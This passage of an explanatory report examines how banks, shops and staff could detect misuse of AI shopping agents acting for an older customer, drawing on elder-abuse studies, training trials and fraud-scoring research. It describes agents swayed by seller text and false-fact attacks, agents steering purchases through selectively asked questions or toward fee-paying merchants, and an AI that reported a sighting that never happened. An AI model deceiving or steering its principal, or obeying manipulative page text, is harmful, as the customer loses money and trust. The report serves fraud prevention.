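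Isolation could be worse with software, and it can happen without any bad intention. Ruth might ask her agent to deal with routine email. If the shop writes to ask whether she wanted the $95 product, the agent may well answer that she did.

### Who gains from a bad purchase

Most of the thieves in FinCEN's reports used the money for their own benefit. An AI agent has no personal expenses, so it is unlikely to pay itself. If it acts against Ruth, the money usually goes to an attacker, a merchant or the company that provides the agent.

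An attacker needs an account or a delivery address to receive the money or goods, and the bank or shop will see it. An unfamiliar account or address is the closest equivalent to a cheque that a human agent writes to himself. It is weak evidence of misuse in a single transaction, since people send presents and pay new plumbers, but it at least gives the third party something to examine.

The merchant's gain is much less informative, because every merchant gains from every sale. In case three the money goes to the outside seller, just as it would if Ruth had wanted the $95 product. The marketplace could learn more by comparing AI agents with human customers. If 40% of the agents that open the listing buy the product but only 3% of the people do, something in the text may be influencing the agents, and an employee could read the listing to check. The explanation might be harmless, such as a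 clear list of measurements that software can easily use.

The provider could profit by steering customers towards merchants that pay it a fee. Meta's plan to charge for transactions that Muse helps arrange creates this possibility, though a fee alone doesn't make the agent disloyal, because the provider can also benefit from an honest decision. To detect steering, somebody would have to examine thousands of orders to see whether the agent favours merchants that pay.

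An agent may favour certain products without being paid to. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had three AI models choose among the same fitness watches in a simulated shop. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25% of the time. No merchant was paying for these choices, so a bank that saw the same gap between two real agents couldn't conclude that one of them was taking commissions.

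A better test would keep the agent and the products the same and change only which merchant pays the fee. The provider could easily run it. If fees were public and changed from time to time, an outsider could run a similar test by checking whether the agent's choices changed with them.

### Experiments on shopping agents' choices

Agents can also choose badly when nobody has paid or attacked them. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products in two rows of four and asked them to choose a good one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges to work out what caused each change in the agents' choices. The three main models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

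In the simplest test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time when the difference was small. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, failed more than 63% of the time when the discount was 1%. These mistakes clearly work against the user, but they don't cost much, since 1% of a $60 purchase is 60 cents. The models made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%.

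Position and badges had larger effects. Allouah and colleagues measured them by fitting a standard statistical model of choice. The model gives each product a score, U, which rises with good ratings and a favourable position and falls with price. The probability that the agent chooses a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U for all eight products.

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.060 to a product's score, and the effect of price was −1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. The badge could therefore offset a price e^(1.060/1.623), or about 1.92, times as high. A product with the badge at $96 would have the same chance of being chosen as the identical product without it at $50. Both prices are under Ruth's limit, and neither order would look odd to a shop or a bank.

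For agents using Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the move offset a price increase of only about 17%. A "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. Advertisers may still benefit, because they often pay for a place near the top of the page.

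Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position, the effect of position remained about as strong. When they also told them to prioritise price, the agents gave more weight to price and less to the badge, though they still favoured some positions. Ruth's agent would probably serve her better if she told it plainly that she doesn't want to pay more than she has to.

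Sellers can exploit such preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, and told it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. A successful rewrite may contain nothing false for anyone to find, unlike the false-fact attacks that Louck and colleagues tested.

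It is harder to say whether these choices hurt the user, because the study had no human shoppers for comparison, and people also favour products that have a badge or appear near the top of a page. Ruth might have chosen the $96 product herself. The badge could also be a reasonable sign of quality, in which case an agent that gives it some weight is doing its job.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two studies by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants in total, that show how difficult the question is. The researchers picked e-books at random to be "sponsored". Participants chose these books substantially more often when an AI tried to persuade them in conversation than when the books merely appeared prominently in search results. But when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, the persuaded group showed no significant sign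 of valuing their books less. The AI clearly served the sponsor, but this measure didn't show that it harmed the customer. A one-dollar offer is a fairly crude test, though, and the result doesn't rule out harm.

*Selective Elicitation* uses simulated shoppers to study a less obvious method, in which an agent influences a purchase through the questions it asks. For example, Ruth's agent could ask whether she wants a quiet vacuum cleaner but never ask how much price matters to her. It would then find a quiet, expensive model that matches her honest answer. The shop would see only the order, and even a full record of the conversation might look like good service unless somebody noticed the missing question. *Selective Elicitation* acknowledges that simulated users are not reliable substitutes for real people, so it is unclear how well this would work on Ruth.

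### Signs that depend on the account's history

A third party can recognize unusual behavior only if it knows what is usual for the principal. The suspicious activity in the CFPB's sample lasted about four months on average, and 197 days when a family member was the suspect. A bank that has had Ruth as a customer for 20 years can compare a period that long with her earlier activity, but a shop that receives its first order from her can't tell whether the order is unusual for her.

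A company may also have a long record of a customer's purchases that lacks the detail needed to spot misuse. If Ruth's agent started buying the most expensive washing powder at her usual supermarket, her bank would see only a slightly larger bill. The supermarket would see the change of brand but not what she buys elsewhere. An attacker who controls her agent could place a $95 order at each of six shops in one afternoon. None of the shops would see anything unusual, and only the bank could notice the $570 total.

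Even a complete history becomes less useful when Ruth starts using an agent. She may have bought everything from three shops because she disliked searching, but her agent can compare 50 in a few seconds. Purchases from new shops or at odd hours are then normal, at least until the agent has its own record.

That record can also change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row, and that it bought noticeably different products. A shop whose customers used such an agent would see many of them change their buying habits at once. This would suggest a model update rather than one stolen account, though a dishonest listing could also affect many agents on the same day.

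A third party can spot other signs without any history of Ruth's account. A shop can see that an order is for ten gift cards, or that the delivery address is linked to other customers' stolen cards. In case three, the marketplace may even have direct evidence of the lie, because it can check its own catalogue to see whether the $60 product is still on sale.

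## What bank and service staff notice

Several research teams have studied how bank, health and social care staff notice signs that someone may be exploiting an older person, and how they act on them. The customers and suspects in these studies were all human, so applying the results to AI agents involves some guesswork.

### What makes bank staff suspicious

In *Detection and prevention of financial abuse against elders*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) asked 70 banking and finance professionals in the UK to judge 35 short scenarios about older customers. Most participants were managers, and only ten were cashiers or customer advisers. The scenarios varied in seven details, including the customer's age and health, the financial problem, and who was in charge of the money. One might describe an 86-year-old woman who is slightly confused at times, runs her own account, and has been asked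 to transfer money overseas to claim a cash prize. For each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that financial abuse was taking place and how likely they were to act.

Three details clearly affected the ratings. The type of problem accounted for 78% of the variation in average certainty, the customer's mental state for 14%, and control of the money for 3%. Age, gender, physical health and who had spotted the problem made little or no difference. The table shows how many points each change added when the other details stayed the same.

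| Change in the scenario | Certainty of abuse | Likelihood of acting |
|---|---|---|
| An overseas cash prize, instead of an unusual cash withdrawal | +30.6 | +26.2 |
| A companion who seems to manipulate the customer, instead of an unusual withdrawal | +24.5 | +21.0 |
| A relative worried about losing an inheritance, instead of an unusual withdrawal | +11.5 | +5.1 |
| An unexplained overdraft, instead of an unusual withdrawal | −3.6 | −1.5 |
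| A customer who is one step more confused, on a three-step scale | +7.6 | +8.3 |
| Another person who can sign for the account, instead of the customer alone | +6.7 | +6.4 |
| The holder of a lasting power of attorney, instead of the customer alone | +4.6 | +3.6 |

The overdraft figures are small enough to be due to chance. The overseas prize, a well-known scam, had the largest effect. Staff were about 15 points more certain when the customer was extremely confused than when the customer was fully alert. That difference is more than three times the effect of a lasting power of attorney, the UK document that can stay in force after the principal loses mental capacity. Staff therefore treated the mere presence of an appointed agent as weak evidence.

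The scenarios were invented and had no correct answers, so the results show what makes staff suspicious but not how often their suspicions are right. Harries and colleagues also warn that staff who are alert to famous scams may miss someone who takes small amounts over a long time.

### Being certain and being willing to act

Davies, Gilhooly and colleagues (2013), in *Factors influencing decision-making by social care and health sector professionals*, ran a similar experiment with 70 people who worked in social care and 82 who worked in health. Participants judged 50 scenarios, which described where the older person lived instead of who controlled the money. Only the type of problem and the person's mental state had a clear effect. Each step towards confusion added 7.7 points to participants' certainty, almost the same as in the bank study.

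The type of problem mattered much less in the health and social care study than it had to the bank staff. It accounted for 27% of the variation in certainty, while mental state accounted for 30%. Bank staff may pay more attention to money, but the two studies also used different lists of problems, and the health and social care list had nothing as obviously suspicious as an overseas prize. Compared with a dispute over an inheritance, certainty rose most when builders took payment and never did the work (10 points) and when money went missing under a power of attorney (8 points).

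In both studies, staff rated their willingness to act higher than their certainty of abuse. Bank staff averaged 56 for certainty and 63 for acting, and health and social care staff averaged 55 and 63. Harries and colleagues worry that staff who act while unsure may accuse innocent people. But the two scales measure different things, so a gap of seven or eight points doesn't show that staff overreact.

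How readily staff act also depends on the action. In a study by Davies and colleagues, social care staff chose to gather more information in 75% of the scenarios but to start formal safeguarding procedures in only 25%. For health staff, the figures were 67% and 18%. Staff can reasonably ask a question on much weaker evidence than they would need to report somebody, because an innocent customer loses little by answering.

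Mental state influenced willingness to act more than twice as much as the type of problem did. Davies and colleagues worry that staff may therefore overlook victims who are alert. Ruth would be easy to overlook for the same reason, since she is fully alert in all four cases, including the one in which a caller deceives her.

### The five steps from noticing to acting

*Framing the detection of elder financial abuse as professional bystander intervention* (Gilhooly, Cairns and colleagues, 2013) adapts a psychological model of why witnesses to an emergency often fail to help, and applies it to bank and health staff. In this model, an employee intervenes only if they notice a cue, interpret it as possible abuse, take personal responsibility, know how to deal with it, and decide to act.

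If, hypothetically, a cashier has an 80% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the cashier must first persuade a manager who then faces the same five steps, the chance falls to about 11%. Training that raised only the cashier's chance of noticing the cue, from 80% to 95%, would raise the 33% to only 39%.

Gilhooly and colleagues interviewed 20 bank employees and 20 health professionals about 77 cases they had dealt with, to see how the model fits real events. Of the 35 bank cases, 11 involved a suspicious third party, often someone trying to take control of the customer's account, and 10 involved a large cash withdrawal. The health professionals described different signs, such as money missing from the home, or a fairly well-off patient with no food in the house. In all the cases, what the employee saw differed from what was normal.

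In 39 of the 77 cases, the employee heard about the problem from a relative, a friend, a colleague or the older person rather than spotting it themselves. One bank manager described a man in a nursing home who had given power of attorney to two men who had befriended him. His daughter, who lived abroad, became suspicious when she visited, and one of the men eventually went to prison. Somebody sued the bank for paying out the money, but the bank won because the signatures were genuine and the customer had agreed to the arrangement.

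### What stops staff from acting

The same interviews produced a count of the obstacles that each group mentioned:

| Obstacle | Mentions by bank staff | Mentions by health staff |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and legislation | 40 | 8 |
| Work environment | 14 | 4 |
| Suspicion of a family member | 11 | 14 |
| Lack of experience | 7 | 6 |
| Difficulty in identifying the abuse | 6 | 14 |

Bank staff had trouble knowing what they were allowed to do about abuse, but seldom complained that they couldn't recognise it. Many said data protection law stopped them from acting, though they generally couldn't explain which part. Others had no time. One cashier wanted to take a customer to an interview room but couldn't leave the counter.

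Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2021), in *Financial abuse of older people by third parties in banking institutions*, found similar problems in Ireland, where they interviewed 20 managers from five banks and five members of a national safeguarding committee. Few managers knew that the health service had a safeguarding team they could refer customers to, and managers rarely contacted the police. Victims often didn't want to take the matter further once they learned that the thief was a relative. The Irish banks' trade body funded the study and helped recruit participants, but had no part in the analysis.

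*Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse* (Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy, 2019) reports a companion survey of 898 Irish bank employees, 66.5% of whom had at some point suspected that somebody was financially abusing a customer. The survey doesn't show how many of these suspicions were correct.

The managers' own methods were simple. One asked a customer who was sure he had won the Spanish lottery whether he had entered it, and he admitted he hadn't. Another let a builder wait in the banking hall while staff sat down with the customer, who said he was unhappy with the work and felt under pressure. When an older customer came in to open a joint account, one manager would say the paperwork needed time, then phone that evening, when the customer was alone, to ask whether they still wanted the account.

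Small thefts were harder to catch. A committee member told Phelan and colleagues about a carer who knew the customer's PIN, took the card from the kitchen, withdrew very small amounts and put the card back. Harries and colleagues thought staff would miss this kind of case. It resembles a shopping agent that wastes $35 at a time.

Using an AI agent increases the number of parties who could each leave a problem to someone else. The shop, the bank and the providers of the wallet and the agent all see part of Ruth's purchase, and each may assume that another has checked it. Research has found that the more people witness an emergency, the less likely anyone is to act. Gilhooly and colleagues suggest the same may happen with financial abuse, but they did not test this.

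### The BankSafe training study

AARP created an online course called BankSafe for employees of banks and credit unions. Participants play a teller, watch videos of realistic cases, look for warning signs of financial exploitation and decide what to do. In 2018 AARP ran a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 financial institutions, and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared employees who took the course with a control group. According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*, trained employees stopped an average of $865 each from leaving customers' accounts, versus $70 for the control group.

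Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* found that trained employees saved 12 times as much money per person as the control group and 16 times as much in total ($900,915 against $54,384, a ratio of about 16.6). Both figures are correct, but the per-person figure is fairer because it adjusts for group size. Dividing the totals by the averages implies about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones, so the trained group would have saved more in total even if the course had done nothing.

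Even that figure may depend heavily on one case. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer avoided losing $500,000. If the pilot total includes this case, it accounts for more than half of what the trained group saved, and without it the average falls to about $385, or 5.5 times the control group's. Leaving out a course's biggest success is a bit harsh, but a result that changes this much because of one customer isn't precise.

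AARP also doesn't explain how employees were chosen for the control group it describes. If keen managers put their staff forward for the course, those branches might have stopped more fraud anyway. The claim that the course worked regardless of earlier training only partly addresses this concern.

The savings figures probably rest on employees' own reports. Trained employees reported more than four times as many suspected incidents, but some of that increase could come from incidents they would previously have handled without reporting them. A reported saving may also be a false alarm if the customer really was paying an honest builder. AARP publishes no count of innocent customers whom staff questioned or delayed. It says its later estimate of $400 million saved since the programme began uses self-reported account data along with the pilot's results.

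AARP made the course, and its BankSafe director, Jilenne Gunther, co-wrote the report on it. The course probably helps, since 5.5 times is still a large difference, but its true effect could be well below the advertised one.

In a smaller trial, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014, *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*) randomly assigned 154 trainee health and social care practitioners to receive training or not. The training explained how experts weigh the information in a case. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* reports that the training improved the trainees' decisions, which the researchers judged partly by how closely their ratings matched the experts'. Random assignment makes this better evidence that training changes judgement. But the trainees judged written cases, and experts can be wrong, so the trial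 doesn't show that the training saved anyone's money.

### Which cues survive when software places the order

AARP describes a case at a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, with many of the cues tellers learn to look for. A visibly shaken woman in her sixties wanted $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat, and turned down both a cashier's cheque and a wire transfer. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her to a private office, where she couldn't give any details about the boat. After 20 minutes she began to explain that a caller posing as a sheriff had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty unless she fed the cash into a cryptocurrency machine. The caller was still waiting on the phone she had left in her car, but she lost no money.

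Suppose the same man calls Ruth, as in case four, and she tells her agent to pay him. The bank can no longer tell that she is afraid, because the agent words the payment request like any other. Only the agent could detect her distress, and only if she mentions it. A provider could train an agent to recognise such a scam and warn her, but the bank couldn't tell whether it had.

Coaching is also harder to detect in an agent. The Ohio woman's cover story failed when Pitts asked about the boat. A language model asked the same question can easily supply a length, an engine and a plausible seller, whether or not any of it is true. Staff who treat a person's vague answers as suspicious shouldn't be reassured when an agent answers fluently.

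When an agent calls, staff also lose the most common cue in Gilhooly and colleagues' bank cases, a companion hovering near the customer. Pitts could talk to the customer alone, and the Irish staff could leave the builder in the banking hall. With an agent, staff have nobody to take aside, and the manipulation may have come from a line of text on a web page that the agent read an hour earlier.

Staff may also not see a customer's confusion, which was a strong factor in both experiments, when an agent acts for the customer. If Ruth became forgetful, her agent would still fill in every form correctly and pay on time, and her bank might take this as a sign that she was managing well. Some signs of confusion could remain. For example, she might order washing powder three times in a week because she had forgotten the earlier orders, but a faulty agent could produce the same pattern.

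The payee is a better cue because every payment needs one. A transfer to an overseas account to claim a prize looks just as odd when an agent requests it. This is encouraging because the overseas prize had the largest effect in Harries and colleagues' experiment.

Urgency is a weaker clue with an agent, because agents do everything quickly. But an agent might pass on a deadline that somebody gave Ruth, such as a demand to pay "within the hour" to avoid arrest. It might also insist on a payment method that nobody can reverse. In Ohio, the customer refused a cheque or a wire transfer, a clue the clerk could get just by offering one.

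Staff may also still notice evasive answers, but these are ambiguous. An agent may have a good reason not to explain a payment, such as Ruth's instruction to keep her affairs private. An agent may also give a false answer confidently. The Claude model that sent the Philadelphia police a tip described a sighting that never happened.

Other people can still warn a company when a customer orders through an agent. Ruth's daughter can phone the bank to say that her mother's agent is paying someone she has never heard of. About half of Gilhooly and colleagues' cases were discovered through such reports, so a company that lets agents handle most of its customer contact should still make it easy for a worried relative to reach a person.

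### Questions for a clerk or call handler

The most useful question is one whose answer the clerk can check. Gunther (2019), in *The BankSafe Journey*, describes a banker who noticed that money was disappearing from an elderly relative's wallet although the relative hadn't bought anything. The banker caught the thief by planting packs of red dye that burst on touch, rather than by questioning people and judging their manner. A clerk can't set such a trap, but can compare an agent's answer with an order record, a catalogue or a mandate.

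In the table, "tested" marks questions that reflect something BankSafe teaches. The pilot tested them only as part of a whole course, so its results don't separate the effect of any single question. The pilot involved human customers and no AI agents. The questions marked "inferred" are based on the agent weaknesses described in earlier sections.

| Question for the agent | Answer that should worry the clerk | Evidence |
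|---|---|---|
| This is unusual for your principal. What is the payment for? | No clear purpose, or one that doesn't fit the payee | Tested |
| What information have you or your principal given the person asking for money? | A password, a card number or a one-time code | Tested |
| What did your principal tell you to do, and when? | An old instruction, or one that doesn't cover this payment | Inferred |
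| Where did you get this account number, or the fact that decided your choice? | A web page, an email or a message from the payee | Inferred |
| Would a slower payment, or one that we can reverse, do instead? | A refusal without a reason, or a deadline that the payee set | Inferred |

The fourth question could catch case three. If a marketplace employee asked Ruth's agent why it chose the $95 product, an honest agent would repeat the seller's false claim, which the employee could check against the catalogue. The third question might catch case two, unless the agent had misread its limit and confidently repeated the mistake.

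In case four, an agent might be more forthcoming than the woman in Ohio. If Ruth had told it about the sheriff and nobody had told it to hide the reason, it might repeat the story to the clerk, who would recognise the scam. Fraudsters would soon learn to give their victims a cover story for the agent as well. The questions are of little use in case one, because the thief controls what his agent says.

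Openness is also risky, because an agent that readily explains its principal's payments to a bank clerk may do the same for a con artist posing as one. Before answering, the agent should verify that it is dealing with the bank, and it should never give out a password or one-time code to prove its good faith.

These questions also take time. Even at five minutes per order, a clerk would need more than eight hours to ask about a hundred $95 purchases, and if one of them turned out like Ruth's, the work would save $35. A few minutes on a $15,000 transfer to a new payee is much easier to justify. Most agent orders go through an ordinary checkout without any employee seeing them, so the questions can help only with phone calls, support chats and payments that an automatic system has flagged for review.

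## Automatic screening of agent payments

Banks and shops already screen payments with software that gives each one a fraud score, an estimate of how likely it is to be fraudulent. Payments with low scores go through, those with very high scores are blocked, and an employee may review those in between. Scoring takes a fraction of a second, so it can cover ordinary checkouts where no clerk asks questions.

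### How a fraud score works

A score combines many weak signals. Suppose 2,000 of every million agent purchases are unauthorised, which makes the odds 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. An order in Ruth's name is going to a new address. If 40% of unauthorised orders and 5% of legitimate ones go to new addresses, this signal is eight times as common among the bad orders. It raises the odds to 8 to 499, a probability of about 1.6%. The order also arrives at 3am. If 20% of unauthorised orders and 10% of legitimate ones arrive at night, the odds double again and the probability is about 3.1%. (These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two signals are independent.)

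Such a signal stops working if agents shop around the clock and 20% of legitimate orders now arrive at night too, because the hour no longer separates legitimate orders from fraudulent ones. A system that still uses the old figures will wrongly double the odds of fraud for a night order.

Real systems learn the weights from past transactions. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Kayode Ogunsusi of American Express describes an experimental one he built for agent payments. It uses the amount compared with the customer's earlier spending, the hour, the time since the last purchase, and whether the customer has used this merchant before. It also uses the agent's identity, a trust score, and the limits on what the agent may spend and do.

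The shop, the card network and the bank each hold part of this information:

| Signal | Shop | Card network, such as Visa | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The browser or app that places the order | What the shop passes on | The devices Ruth uses for banking |
| Location | Internet address and delivery address | Where the merchant is | Ruth's home address |
| Speed | Orders on its own site | Payments with the card at many shops | All payments from her accounts |
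| Spending history | Her purchases at this shop | Her purchases with this card | Her card payments, transfers and bills |
| Payee | The seller, if the shop is a marketplace | The merchant's record with many customers | The accounts she has paid before |
| Session behaviour | Typing, clicks and pauses at the checkout | Little or nothing | The same, but only in its own app or website |

In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) also count the agent's reasoning and the principal's authorisation as useful evidence, and conclude that no single party sees all of it. They attribute the strength of card-network scoring more to the number of merchants it covers than to the algorithm.

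Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, a company whose tools let agents spend money. Their benchmark simulates agents paying for online services, using prices and failure rates from real transactions. It contains 20 kinds of attack or improper charge. They tuned a set of checks to flag at most 10% of legitimate sessions, and the checks flagged 6.5%. The checks flagged eight of the 20 kinds no more often than legitimate sessions, so they couldn't detect those kinds. Each kind has only 23 to 46 test sessions, so small differences between kinds mean little.

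### What happens to each signal when an agent orders

A familiar device normally counts in a customer's favour. If Ruth's agent runs on her laptop, the shop sees her usual device, but it would also see that device if somebody had taken over the agent. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the shop sees a machine Ruth has never used. Thousands of other customers' orders may come from the same machine, which could also be a sign of a thief using many stolen cards. One solution is to treat the signed agent as a kind of device with its own record. Visa already feeds data from its Trusted Agent Protocol into its fraud models.

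Location can mislead in the same way. If Ruth lives in Ohio and her agent runs in a data centre in Ireland, a rule that compares the buyer's internet address with the cardholder's home will flag every purchase the agent makes for her. The delivery address is still a useful check, because the washing powder she orders has to be physically delivered.

Speed is harder to judge. FICO, which sells fraud-scoring software, argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that agents make speed useless as a signal, since an authorised agent can legitimately carry out hundreds of transactions in seconds. This is probably too strong for household shopping. Ruth doesn't need hundreds of purchases a minute, and an agent that tries 300 different card numbers is suspicious however fast software normally works. But the evidence for speed checks is also weak. In the benchmark, Srivastava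 and Paul caught only 11% of the sessions in which an agent paid suspiciously often, while wrongly flagging 6.5% of legitimate sessions.

Spending history did much better in Ogunsusi's experiment. With basic transaction details alone, the system had an F1 score of 0.52 (1 is perfect). Adding the customer's history raised it to 0.67, and adding information about the agent raised it only slightly further, to 0.69. However, Ogunsusi created the data by attaching simulated agents to about 1.3 million synthetic card purchases designed to resemble ordinary shopping. The agents therefore mostly shop as the customers did, which real agents may not do.

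A bank could also keep a separate history for the agent. When Srivastava and Paul compared payments with each agent's past spending, they caught 90% of payments over the agent's limit and 89% of sessions in which the amounts crept upwards. A new agent has no history, though, and a seller could raise prices slowly enough that the higher prices look normal.

The payee is still a useful signal for bank transfers, since the bank can see that Ruth has never paid this account before or that other customers have complained about it. Card payments to a dishonest shop are harder to screen. Visa warns that criminals build fake shops with prices far below normal to attract shopping agents. A card network might notice that a shop opened last week and already has many disputed payments, but this doesn't protect the shop's first customers.

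A genuine seller that overcharges is even harder to catch. Srivastava and Paul's checks flagged only 3% of sessions in which a seller charged 15% to 70% more than it had quoted. Prices also rise for honest reasons, and 14.6% of legitimate purchases in the benchmark cost over 15% more than the quote. The checks therefore had to allow increases of up to 45%, so they missed most of the overcharging. Srivastava and Paul think the best unused evidence is what the same seller charges other buyers, which a dishonest seller can't easily distort without changing its price for everyone.

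If the agent orders through a direct software connection, the shop has no session behaviour to record, since nobody types or clicks. If the agent uses a web page, the shop can still record its clicks, but it learns little about Ruth from them because the software makes them. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) explains that phone apps can identify people by how they touch the screen. A bank can't identify Ruth this way when her agent does the tapping, because a thief could be using the same product.

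Many existing systems also treat automation itself as a bad sign. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, behavioural detection was designed on the assumption that every visitor was either a human or a bot. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services to merchants, warns that shops are already declining legitimate agent purchases as bot traffic (*Chargebacks911 Warns Merchants That AI Shopping Agents Are Triggering False Fraud Alerts*, Financial IT, 2026). This is plausible, but the company doesn't say how many purchases have been declined this way.

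Ogunsusi's system caught every simulated purchase outside the agent's permitted scope, but it had the permissions and only needed to compare each purchase with them. A bank can do the same only if it receives Ruth's signed limit. The system caught only 72% of purchases by compromised agents, meaning legitimate agents that somebody had manipulated or taken over, and it approved about 27% of those purchases outright. If a thief took over Ruth's agent and stayed under $100 per item, the purchases would be of this kind.

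### A million agent purchases

Suppose an automatic check screens a million agent purchases, of which 2,000 are unauthorised, and catches 80% of the unauthorised ones. The table shows the results for two false alarm rates. The average order of $218 is what Forter found among its merchants, and the other figures are illustrative. Suppose also that the shop makes a 20% profit, or about $44, on a good order and loses the $174 it paid for the goods on a fraudulent one.

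| | 1% false alarm rate | 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised purchases flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Unauthorised purchases missed | 400 | 400 |
| Legitimate purchases flagged | 9,980 | 998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 62% |
| Legitimate sales lost if the shop declines every flagged order | $2.18 million | $218,000 |
| Profit lost on those sales | $435,000 | $44,000 |
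| Fraud losses avoided | $279,000 | $279,000 |
| Time to review every flagged order, at five minutes each | 965 hours | 217 hours |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the shop would lose more by declining every flagged order than it would save. At 0.1%, it would save more than six times as much as it lost. The check catches the same number of bad orders in both cases, so whether it is worth having depends on the false alarm rate.

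Reviewing the flagged orders looks much cheaper. At $30 an hour, 965 hours would cost about $29,000, or $18 for each unauthorised order flagged. This assumes that the reviewer can tell authorised orders from unauthorised ones, which is doubtful because the reviewer often sees little more than the software did. A reviewer looking at Ruth's $240 order would see her usual account and address, and would have to ask her whether she had authorised it.

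The base rate of 0.2% may also be too high. FF News reports that in 2022, authorised payment frauds made up 30 of every million payments received at Santander and 180 of every million at Metro Bank. Those are bank transfers, so the rate for agent purchases could be different. But if 180 of the million purchases were bad, the check with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 144 of them alongside 9,998 good ones, and only 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

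A shop can't choose the lower false alarm rate and still catch 80% of the bad orders, because with the same evidence, a stricter threshold catches fewer of them. Srivastava and Paul's checks caught 69% of attacks when allowed to flag 20% of legitimate sessions, but only 26% when allowed to flag 1%. Combining several checks carelessly also increases false alarms. Seven checks, each set to flag 10% of legitimate sessions, together sent 47% of sessions to review.

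Ogunsusi's system caught 65% of fraudulent transactions and wrongly stopped or questioned 1.03% of legitimate ones, which the study calls a relatively low burden. Only about 0.6% of the transactions were fraudulent, so these rates imply that roughly 27% of its flags were correct. In the illustrative million purchases, where fraud is rarer, that figure would fall to 11%. The fraud it caught accounted for 83% of the money involved in fraud, because larger frauds were easier to spot. The system would be less likely to catch small misuse like Ruth's $35 loss.

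### Orders that disappear without a complaint

When a shop wrongly declines a person's card, the customer often tries again or calls the bank. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that an agent may instead drop the purchase or go to another shop without telling anyone. If Ruth's agent buys her washing powder from a competitor, the first shop never learns that it turned away a good order.

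This can make a bad system look good. The shop sees fewer fraudulent orders and no angry customers, and it can't tell from its approval rate how many sales it lost. If an agent also learns to avoid shops that decline its orders, the shop could lose several later sales because of one false alarm. It would help if the agent told Ruth about the refusal and the shop gave her a way to correct it.

Wrong flags can do more harm at a bank than at a shop. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes UK banks freezing accounts they suspected of receiving stolen money. A consumer organisation told the evaluators how such freezes and delays affected a woman with very limited mobility who relied on online banking. Delays can also stop a business from paying its staff on time.

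Checking a very small payment can cost far more than the payment is worth. The agents in Srivastava and Paul's data bought services such as individual data lookups, at a median price of $0.007. At an assumed $1 per review, having a person check a payment of that size would cost 143 times as much as the payment itself. Running the checks on the test traffic would cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. They recommend collecting evidence about an agent over many payments and only then having a person examine the agent. Screening broke even in their calculation at a median payment of about five cents, so the problem largely disappears for household shopping.

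### A deceived customer on the right device

In Ruth's fourth case, where a caller tricks her into sending money, a score designed to detect impostors has little to detect because the login is correct, the device is familiar and the agent is hers. People in the UK lost £316 million to this kind of fraud, called authorised payment fraud, in the first half of 2026, according to banking industry figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That was up 22% on a year earlier, across 138,345 cases. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million over the same period.

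| Authorised payment fraud in the UK, first half of 2026 | Losses |
|---|---|
| Investment scams | £126.3 million |
| Purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive or don't exist | £66 million |
| Advance fee scams, such as a charge to release a prize | £34 million |
| Other types | About £90 million |

Purchase scams made up about 69% of the cases and averaged roughly £690 each. They matter most for shopping agents, because the agent itself might find the fake seller.

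Banks can still look for an unusual amount, a new payee, or a receiving account that behaves like one used to pass on stolen money (a money mule account). They can also use information from outside the payment. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes Scams Signal, through which mobile networks send banks warning signs in real time. This can help when somebody on the phone is talking the customer through the payment. But if Ruth tells her agent about the payment and it pays an hour later, the call may be over before the bank checks.

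The bank's name check, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. Frontier Economics reports that the check covers about 99% of transfers made through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant bank transfers. Regulators introduced it partly to stop scams in which someone gives a customer false account details for a payee the customer knows. In 2025, losses to invoice scams, fake messages from company executives, and impersonation scams fell to record lows, while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

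This pattern fits a check that detects false names but not false stories. A romance scam victim may type the account holder's correct name, and the names will match. But banks changed many other things over the same period, and criminals may have moved from one type of scam to another, so the totals don't show how much fraud the name check prevented.

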